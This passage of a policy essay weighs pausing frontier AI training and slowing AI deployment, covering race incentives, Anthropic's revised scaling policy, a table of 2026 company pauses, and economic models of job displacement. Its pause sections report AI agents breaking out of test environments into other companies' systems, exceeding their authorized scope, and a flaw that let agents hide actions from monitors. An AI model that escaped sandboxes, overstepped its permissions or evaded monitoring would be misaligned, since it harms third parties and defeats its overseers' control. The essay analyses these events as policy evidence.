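Evaluators could solve this second problem, because each company needs only to be sure that the other has slowed. They could not solve the first, in which a company would race if it knew its rival was slowing. A government could change that by fining a company more than $20 billion for racing. Whether Amodei's first step can achieve much without the second therefore depends partly on how bad the companies expect a disaster to be. With these probabilities, a company that expected a disaster to cost it more than $600 billion would slow even if its rival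 did not. An executive who expected a catastrophe on that scale would still have a reason to race only if they believed that their own company's restraint would hardly change the odds.

Amodei thinks a company can also benefit from being careful. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts good recruits, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the table, a reward of more than $20 billion for slowing would work as well as a fine. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits his theory, but it required little sacrifice, and a much better test would be whether a rival copied a delay of several months.

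A deal between two companies would also include too few developers. Google has launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plans but quotes them at length. Each additional company makes a voluntary deal harder, because one company that keeps racing can be enough to spoil it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

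Anthropic's conduct has largely matched the table's predictions. The company promised at its founding to hold back when necessary, and it formalized that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for stronger models. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Such a promise was always going to be hard to keep. A magazine profile reproduced on Readwise describes Amodei in the days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

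In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This corresponds to the −10 in the table that A gets by slowing while B races.

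The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the new commitment very weak. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that will pause only when it has a significant lead will seldom have to. It is least likely to have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

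That headline was premature, because Anthropic suspended some training six months later and delayed more in November. It was no longer obliged to pause, but it could still choose to. Amodei now promises in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains how he would find this out, or why he would then stop. The old pledge at least told outsiders what Anthropic had to have in place before it could continue, while the new promise depends entirely on what its leaders believe.

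### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses were the most far-reaching. In July, its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and other companies' systems. Immediately afterward, OpenAI halted the use of frontier models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet, as it recounts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed these workloads one by one and restarted each once it judged that safe.

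OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. By then it had a second reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach "Critical" for cyberattack skills, the top level on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

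Anthropic's suspension that summer was narrower. After its agents twice took unauthorized actions, the company stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These are simulated workplaces where a model practices tasks with real tools. The company also halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. At the end of that month, it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

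| Company and date | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Who decided on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Sales, other research | Varied; many Astra runs were still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same attack, and Astra's possible cyber skills | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Sales, smaller runs | Two weeks | OpenAI |
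| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Sales, smaller runs, safety tests | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents with its agents | Higher-risk training environments, outside cyber tests | Sales, other training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Sales | 11 days | OpenAI, after its own tests |
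| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct in tests | Public release planned for October | Sales of earlier models, work on later ones | Shelved | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Sales, smaller research projects | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic |

The last column has the same answer in every row. OpenAI does have two bodies that can question such decisions, but they belong to the company or to the foundation behind it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

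### How the September pause ended, and GPT-6.2

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's setup. Some moved from one system to another and reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate with agents OpenAI had meant to isolate them from. The company then fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training.

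The standard for resuming was lower than it may sound. OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A route that took effort to exploit, or that agents could use only in full view of the monitors, would meet this standard. This may be sensible, since no network is perfectly secure and monitors can catch what network restrictions miss. But OpenAI chose both the standard and the test, and the public learned of the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. During those three weeks, a rival that had slowed down alongside OpenAI would have been doing so alone.

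Outside groups had reviewed some of OpenAI's defenses, but not this decision. The day before the announcement, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

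On 17 November, 47 days after training resumed, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Subscribers to several paid ChatGPT plans and developers using the API got access the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

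OpenAI's statement about resuming training mentions only its "frontier models", so GPT-6.2 may or may not have been among the models whose training was interrupted. If it was, it lost 11 days of reinforcement learning to the September pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more to customers, who had been due a new flagship in October and got one 17 to 47 days later, depending on which October date OpenAI had in mind.

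The replacement was also more dangerous by OpenAI's own ratings. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company rated both new models Critical for cyberattack skills. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. These safeguards fit the idea of pacing, but the summer's alarm over such models delayed them by a few weeks at most.

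### Were these more than engineering delays?

A skeptic would call all of this ordinary engineering. Companies postpone products when they find faults, and they decide for themselves when the faults are fixed. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop agents from breaking into other companies' systems, because a developer whose agents do that will face lawsuits and lose customers, and because a model that strays outside its authorized scope is a bad product.

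OpenAI's statements partly support the skeptic. The company told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, and at the same briefing Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also routinely makes brief stops like this one. In another case, it paused internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, because staff saw unwanted behavior that the usual tests had missed. It wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

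But the pauses had costs and led to lasting changes. OpenAI says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored. It has also adopted a small trigger for pausing, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively rule this out within 30 minutes. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

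On balance, the skeptic describes the pauses correctly, though they still had value. The September stop revealed escape routes that OpenAI had not known about, and it is much better to find those with training switched off. But none of the pauses shows that a company would stop for long. The fixes took days or weeks, so no company had to choose between resuming training with a safety problem unsolved and letting a rival get ahead. OpenAI would have faced that choice if the agents had kept finding ways out for six months.

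Anthropic's November delay is harder to dismiss, because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and says he will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January. The company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, but some of the work to be done protects its own property, such as the model's weights. Customers also already had new models, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

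Anthropic's other step in November was the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when he should stop. After reading the second essay, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

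Häggström's complaint can be checked against Amodei's own goal of giving researchers the extra year or two he thinks they need. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six of the 14-day waits that Anthropic will observe on its own add up to 12 weeks. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which roughly meets his goal. Anthropic's waits are about a fifth as long. Both totals overstate the delay, because other research would continue during each wait.

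## The case for slowing deployment when jobs disappear

Slowing the training of new models does little for a worker whose employer is still adopting last year's model. People who worry mainly about jobs therefore want to manage how fast employers adopt AI, and care less about how fast developers improve it. Even if AI does not make society poorer, they argue, displaced workers take time to find other work, and the labor market can absorb only so many of them at once. If so, a given amount of automation does more harm when it arrives over one year than over four.

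### Anthropic's unemployment tiers

Anthropic, which sells AI, supports this view with conditions. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework*, whose proposals for the United States depend on how high unemployment rises.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with jobs changing faster than workers can adapt | Investment accounts for all citizens, wage insurance, tax credits for employers that retrain and keep staff |
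| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for workers in the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, perhaps funded by new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

Once disruption reaches Tier 2 levels and exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would back government rules and incentives that control how quickly individual firms displace workers. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to its competitors. An insurer that kept its claims staff while its rivals automated would have higher costs, and the staff might still lose their jobs when customers left for cheaper insurers.

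This commitment appears in the introduction, but the list of Tier 2 measures contains no rule about pace. Anthropic doesn't say how fast is too fast, or whether the rules would bind AI developers, the employers who use their products, or both. The commitment also puts little burden on the company for now, because US unemployment has reached 10% in only three brief periods since the Second World War, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020.

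A rule that binds every firm would also be hard to write. Suppose the government let each employer replace at most 2% of its staff with AI every quarter. A new company that handled insurance claims entirely with AI would comply because it had no staff to replace, even as it took business from firms that still employed people. An established firm could stop hiring and use AI to do the work of people who left, without dismissing anyone. To close these gaps, the government would have to limit how much work AI does, which is much harder to measure than dismissals.

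### AI furlough and taxes on AI use

A government could make displacement more expensive instead of limiting it directly. Kaminska (2026), in *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, proposes that any worker made redundant by AI should automatically receive shares in the company. The stake would depend on the worker's old salary and on the productivity gained by replacing them. The company would issue new shares, so its existing owners would pay rather than taxpayers.

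The name is misleading because this scheme pays people who lose their jobs, while the pandemic furlough schemes that inspired it kept people employed. It could still slow displacement. Suppose a company replaces 50 workers and owes each $100,000 in shares. Its owners gain only if automation adds more than $5 million to the company's value, so they would drop projects that add less. Kaminska wants this effect because she thinks managers cut staff for short-term margins without asking who will buy their products.

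The scheme requires somebody to decide which redundancies AI caused, and employers would have a strong reason to blame a reorganization or weak demand instead. Workers would also hold their compensation in a single company and lose it if that company failed. Kaminska accepts this risk as market discipline, but it makes the compensation poor insurance for someone who has just lost a salary. The scheme would do nothing for young people the company never hired.

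A tax on AI use doesn't require the government to determine whether AI caused a job loss, because it applies to every use. Anthropic lists levies measured by tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), computing power or revenue as possible sources of money in Tier 3. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) includes token taxes among its options for when AI companies capture more of the economy's growth. Both proposals are mainly meant to raise revenue, and any slowdown in deployment is a side effect. The tax is also blunt, since a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes would pay the same rate as a call center that uses it to replace its staff.

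### A queue for new jobs

A simple example shows the economic argument for slowing down. Suppose AI displaces one million workers, and the labor market can re-employ 25,000 of them a month. If employers make the change over 12 months, about 83,000 people lose their jobs each month while 25,000 find new ones. The number of displaced workers without jobs peaks at 700,000 and takes another 28 months to fall to zero, and the average wait for a new job is 14 months. If employers take 40 months instead, 25,000 people lose their jobs each month and 25,000 find new ones, so no backlog builds up. But the savings from automation arrive 14 months later on average.

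| Displacement spread over | Largest queue | Average wait for a new job | Average delay in savings, compared with 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 700,000 | 14 months | None |
| 24 months | 400,000 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 40 months | None | None | 14 months |
| 60 months | None | None | 24 months |

On the first three schedules, the last worker starts a new job in month 40. Slowing deployment keeps people in their old jobs until new ones are available, but it doesn't get anyone a new job sooner. Each month of waiting it prevents gives up one month of savings, so slowing is worthwhile only if preventing a month of waiting is worth more than a month of savings. Delay beyond 40 months gives up further savings without preventing any more waiting.

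Whether slowing deployment is worthwhile depends on how much AI improves on the worker it replaces. If a worker earns $4,000 a month and AI can do identical work for $1,000, the employer saves $3,000 a month by switching, while the worker loses $4,000 for each month without a job. Slowing deployment is worthwhile in this case because the worker loses more than the employer saves. It may not be if AI does the work much better, or does so much more of it that customers also gain. The worker's free time offsets some of the lost income, though people who are anxiously looking for work may not enjoy it much.

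The example makes two large simplifications. It fixes the number of people who can find work each month, although companies and customers may spend their savings in ways that create jobs. It also assumes that everyone in the queue keeps looking.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, drops the assumption that displaced workers will wait indefinitely for new work. In his model, they enter a retraining system with limited capacity. Some move into new occupations, while others give up and leave the labor force for good. Workers are more likely to give up when the system is crowded and when wages in the new occupations are low, and faster AI adoption increases the crowding and lowers those wages.

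The model fixes the share of jobs that AI eventually automates and varies only the speed of adoption. The share of workers displaced per year peaks at the eventual share of jobs automated, multiplied by the speed and divided by four. If AI eventually automates 20% of jobs and the speed is 0.2 a year, the peak is 1% of workers per year. Doubling the speed raises the peak to 2%, but the total is still 20%.

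Faster adoption can raise wages in the occupations that AI cannot take over while leaving fewer people working in them, so a government that watched only wages would think the transition had gone well. In one of Levy Yeyati's calibrations, wages in these occupations eventually end up 5 percentage points higher under fast adoption than under slower adoption, because fewer people have completed retraining and there is less competition for the jobs. The share of the population working in them is 8 points lower.

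In Levy Yeyati's model, companies adopt AI too fast because none of them bears the harm its adoption does by crowding other workers' retraining. This result assumes that permanently leaving the labor force is considerably worse for society than being unemployed. If that assumption is wrong, the model may give no reason to slow down. The case for slowing is also weaker if new kinds of work appear faster. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that his main version leaves out how AI's productivity raises other workers' wages, which overstates the benefit of intervening. He also leaves empirical testing to later work.

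He wants governments to build more retraining capacity and then let AI adoption accelerate, rather than simply hold AI back. More capacity raises the best speed of adoption. In the example of one million workers, re-employing 50,000 people a month instead of 25,000 would cut the average wait on the 12-month schedule from 14 months to 4 without delaying any savings. But retraining capacity is most useful if it exists before displacement peaks. A government that discovers it has too little can still impose a temporary limit on adoption.

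### Temporary taxes on automation

Two other models support slowing adoption with a temporary tax. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies the automation of routine American jobs, such as data entry, since 1985. Workers left these jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year. Their incomes fell 12% by 2000 before recovering by 2025, so most of the harm came from the transition. In the model, the best response would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5–10% for the first decade and then phase out the tax. This would have eliminated these workers' losses.

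The key assumption is that the government can't identify people who lost out to automation and pay them directly. It can offer unemployment benefits, but those also go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. If the government could target its help, Lehr and Restrepo would prefer that to a tax, since payments to displaced workers would not discourage useful automation.

They also distinguish taxing the use of a technology from slowing its progress, which is close to the difference between restricting deployment and pausing training. For routine jobs, and for American industries exposed to Chinese imports, they estimate no gain from slower progress, even without a tax. A small tax stops only the uses that were barely worthwhile, and the government can distribute the revenue from the rest. Slower progress makes every use more expensive without raising any revenue. A legal quota on adoption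 would fall in between, because it would hold back the least valuable uses but let the companies allowed to automate keep money that a tax would have raised for workers.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that even a government that does not care about inequality has reason to slow automation. Displaced workers can expect to earn more again after finding a new occupation, but banks will not lend them much against those future earnings, so money is worth most to them just after they lose their jobs. Companies ignore this when they decide how soon to automate, so they automate too early.

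When the model is calibrated to the US economy, the best policy lengthens the time until the transition is half complete from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. By the model's measure of social welfare, the overall gain is a modest but worthwhile 0.20%. If the government could fully make up for workers' inability to borrow, this reason for slowing down would disappear. The model also doesn't support a permanent tax.

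Both calibrations describe automation that took decades, so their tax rates are probably a poor guide to AI. If the price of AI work halved every year, the decline would cancel a 10% tax in about seven weeks. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the price can fall much faster. To slow adoption, a tax would have to be much higher, or rise as AI became cheaper, and it would then stop many clearly worthwhile uses.

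A tax can fall more heavily on some uses of AI than others. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo explain why a tax aimed at automation can raise employment. When automating a task is barely worthwhile for an employer, it adds little productivity but still displaces workers. Replacing a receptionist with a phone system that is 1% cheaper saves almost nothing and eliminates a job. A well-aimed tax would prevent that replacement but still allow one that halved the cost.

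In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) favor innovations that make labor more useful, especially the labor of people with low incomes. Their earlier draft (2020) gave the example of intelligent assistants that make workers more productive. Steering of this kind changes the direction of progress but may not slow it.

Slowing deployment is most valuable where the social safety net works badly. Its value rises at first as AI makes labor worth less, but eventually falls, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Few people would want to protect jobs that AI could do better at almost no cost if there were another way to share the proceeds. Anthropic's framework similarly supports managing the pace of displacement at about 10% unemployment and shifts toward replacing income beyond that.

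### Slower adoption while harms are still unknown

Another argument for gradual adoption is that nobody yet knows how harmful AI will be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that may turn out to cause a disaster. The harms they have in mind include mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each industry should therefore wait to switch until the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss, which depends on the probability of a disaster, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the size of the damage.

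Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In one numerical example, the probability of eventual disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the probability would have fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a technology that improves faster can do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when more of the benefit lies far in the future.

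The long waits come from several pessimistic guesses, including that half of the industries cannot switch back and that the damage is between one and five times what an industry produces with the technology. If every industry could switch back at once, the model would give no reason to wait for a technology that was already more productive. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents the harmful uses. When some uses are much riskier than others, they suggest taxing each use according to the harm its users don't bear, or temporarily banning only the riskiest ones.

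The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. In Gans's model, people discover harm only through use, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that full use of AI brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also causes damage worth 30 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −2. But if society can stop after discovering harm, the second period has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. Discounted by 10%, that is 5.4, so trying AI is worth 3.4 in total. If society cannot stop, there is also a 40% chance of losing 20 in the second period, and the total falls to −3.8.

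Gans's assumption about learning is more realistic for jobs. He points out that laboratory tests may reveal the direct effects of AI but not how people and markets adjust to it. A test can show that a model answers customers' questions correctly, but not what 100,000 former call-center workers will do next, which we can learn only after AI is used at work.

It is less clear whether the harm is reversible. An employer can cancel an AI contract and rehire, but workers who have left the labor force may never return, and a young person who missed a first job has lost years of experience. This combination favors introducing AI in stages, with wide use in some industries or regions and limits in others. Doing so would produce evidence about employment without putting every worker's job at risk at once. It would also be politically awkward, since a government would have to choose whose jobs to expose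 first.

### What the labor market shows

The clearest evidence of damage so far concerns young workers. Anthropic's framework cites two American studies as signs that employment of entry-level workers has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated one of them, the Stanford study "Canaries in the Coal Mine", in August 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement.

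These findings are compatible. A company that needs less help with simple programming or paperwork can stop hiring graduates long before it dismisses anyone. Experienced workers may keep their jobs because they know things a model doesn't, or because dismissing them is unpleasant and expensive. The gap is a serious warning, but it is weak evidence that employment will fall across the whole labor market. It also doesn't prove that AI caused all of the shortfall, since higher interest rates or a correction after overhiring could reduce employment in some of the same occupations.

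The evidence does not support a general restriction on deployment now. Under Anthropic's own proposals, current conditions would still fall in Tier 1, where the measures mainly prepare workers and give employers reasons to keep them. It is harder to tell whether a government that waits for stronger evidence would see it in time to act.

### Unemployment as a trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its primary trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. Politicians would find it hard to dispute the number afterward, and companies could plan for it. But the rate rises only after people have lost their jobs. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so a rise from 5% to 10% means that about 8.5 million more are out of work. A limit on further displacement would then slow the growth in unemployment, but people already out of work would still have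 to wait for jobs.

Anthropic describes a similar problem with a US law that, since 1970, has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Delay is harder to correct with a limit on displacement, because benefits can be paid retroactively but lost jobs can't easily be restored.

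The national unemployment rate can also barely rise when a small group is severely harmed. Suppose that without AI, 2 million people aged 22 to 25 would work in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall would mean 380,000 fewer people in those jobs. If all of them were unemployed, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the national rate. The actual increase would be smaller, because many would have found other work or gone back to college.

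Official statistics don't count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed. If 10 out of 100 people in the labor force are unemployed and 3 of them give up, the unemployment rate falls from 10% to 7.2%, though nobody has found a job. In Levy Yeyati's model, the worst consequence of rapid adoption is that people leave the labor force permanently. A restriction that ended when unemployment fell might therefore end because of the harm it was meant to prevent. Anthropic recommends watching other signals too, including labor force participation, wages, and labor's share of national income.

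American unemployment has reached 10% in three postwar periods, none of them because of AI. They followed high interest rates, a financial crisis and a pandemic, and limiting automation would have been a strange response to any of them. In future, it may be even harder to tell whether AI or a recession caused job losses, because employers tend to automate in bad times. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. If an employer cuts staff when sales fall and replaces them with AI when sales recover, both the recession and AI have contributed to the job losses.

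Anthropic wants AI developers and employers to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers, and wants a government unit to track the effects by industry. A government could use this data to set triggers for particular occupations and act before the national rate moved. But narrower triggers would go off by chance more often and give employers more reason to dispute how their staff were classified.

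A rise in unemployment should probably trigger a rapid review rather than automatic restrictions. A review would be slower and less certain, and officials under pressure from AI companies might find reasons not to act. But automatic restrictions could hold back the recovery from a recession that AI did not cause, just when employers most needed to cut costs.

### Income support as the alternative

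The strongest alternative to slowing deployment is to let employers automate while the government supports the people who lose their jobs. If automation saves more than these workers lose while waiting for new jobs, the government could tax some of the savings, compensate all of them, and still leave the rest of society better off. Slowing deployment would give up those savings to prevent a loss that money could cover.

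Some of the evidence on such support is encouraging. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic which suggest that longer unemployment benefits did little to stop people from looking for work. Wage insurance temporarily tops up the income of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. AI Frontiers reports that one American wage insurance program raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8–17% and largely paid for itself. Anthropic notes less encouraging results from Canada and Germany, so policymakers should not assume that a large program would pay for itself.

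Compensating displaced workers would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give the average automated worker about $20,000, in today's value, to match what their tax on automation achieves for that worker. For one million workers, this comes to $20 billion. A rich country could afford that, but the United States has never spent close to that much on Trade Adjustment Assistance, its closest existing program. If AI displaced tens of millions of workers, compensation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

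Paying for income support becomes harder as AI replaces more labor. Governments generally tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so a shift from wages to profits reduces their revenue just as more people need help. They would have to tax capital more, or tax AI use. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* examines a democracy in which workers are the majority and policy serves their interests. The best policy in that case is to tax capital at a higher rate than labor in the long run and pay workers the difference. A legislature might take years to agree on that, and people waiting for support would have little to live on in the meantime.

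The payments also have to reach people. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. They took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to a figure Anthropic cites. Slowing deployment makes more sense in countries that cannot deliver support quickly, as Korinek and Stiglitz's result on safety nets would also suggest.

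Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, employers cut hours instead of staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But that crisis was temporary, and most of the jobs were still needed when it ended. If AI has permanently replaced a job, short-time work pays people to stay in an occupation they will have to leave. Anthropic shares this concern and says it would phase out some of its own early measures if demand for labor fell permanently.

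The case for slowing deployment therefore depends on whether new jobs will open up for displaced workers. If they will, a temporary slowdown lets people move straight into them and protects things that a benefit payment does not replace, such as skills and the sense of being useful. It might also prevent unrest that could lead to calls for an outright ban. If no new jobs are coming, slowing only postpones the loss, and governments would do better to use the time to build a system that can pay people who no longer have work. A government in the middle of a shock would not know which situation it was in. That is a good reason to start with income support and retraining, and to slow deployment only where workers are losing jobs faster than that help can reach them.

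## The case against pausing

Opponents of a pause think it would do more harm than the shock that prompted it. But few of them object to every pause, and some of the best known say a company that loses control of its own models should stop work. Their main objections apply to different pauses.

| Objection | Pauses it counts against |
|---|---|
| Rivals abroad gain ground | Those that one country makes alone |
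| The danger is exaggerated | All |
| Companies already have reason to be careful | Those that bind the whole industry |
| Restrictions protect the largest companies | Those that the largest companies help to design |
| Benefits arrive later | All, and long ones most |
| Hardware accumulates | Those that leave construction and research running, then end abruptly |
| Safety researchers need new models to study | Very early ones and very long ones |

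### Rivals abroad gain ground

President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because he wants to keep the American lead over China. He also argues that winning would help address AI's risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

The strongest argument against pausing concerns safety as well as power. The country with the best models can find flaws in its own software before an enemy does, and it has the most influence over how others use AI. If it stops, it may lose that position to a less careful government. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, says that if the United States pauses all development, China "will race ahead" (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). There is little sign that China would stop too. Its foreign ministry responded to the September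 debate by criticizing "fearmongering" and urging countries to develop AI openly, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Someone who wants to race has to believe both that AI will be decisive and that its builders can control it, and supporters of a pause dispute the second belief.

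The objection is much weaker against a joint pause, but China would have to agree to one. So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on an incident-reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomes but which falls far short of a shared limit on training. Against a short American pause, the objection is stronger the faster China could catch up. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and that the US government has other ways to hold China back.

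### The danger is exaggerated and defenses are improving

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. He told CBS in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, but he considers safety an engineering problem and says apocalyptic warnings have no scientific basis. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also thinks companies have made great progress in defending against cyberattacks.

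The events of 2026 give some support to the case against pausing. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI has since fixed other flaws it found. Engineers have made many technologies safer by learning from small failures. If small AI failures continue to come before any large ones, companies can keep building and fix each fault as it appears.

But most supporters of a slowdown don't need to claim that AI could end the world, the risk that Huang puts at zero. Even the internet takeover that Amodei fears would not end it. Small failures are also weak evidence about large ones, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been too weak to do worse. People can learn by fixing failures only while they can notice each one and recover from it.

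Huang's position is less absolute than his 0% figure. In August, when Trump phoned him on stage at a conference and called AI fears a hoax, Huang did not adopt the word, and he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, considers that advice close to the pacing proposals. By September Huang was telling companies to run as fast as they could, though he still thought a company should stop to fix an unsafe product. He consistently rejects a slowdown that everyone has to join. Such a slowdown would reduce his chip sales, but his opponents have commercial interests too, and neither fact shows how dangerous AI is.

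### Companies already have reason to be careful

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and companies can be liable for harm their systems cause. He expects trust and alignment to distinguish one model from another (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). As evidence that companies respond to these incentives, he says Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any rival to wait.

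Meta's release delay counts against the claim that no company can slow down much alone, but it is no evidence that Meta would stop training. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the extra time Meta would have needed anyway. If Sacks is right that only Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier, Meta's delay did not slow the frontier at all.

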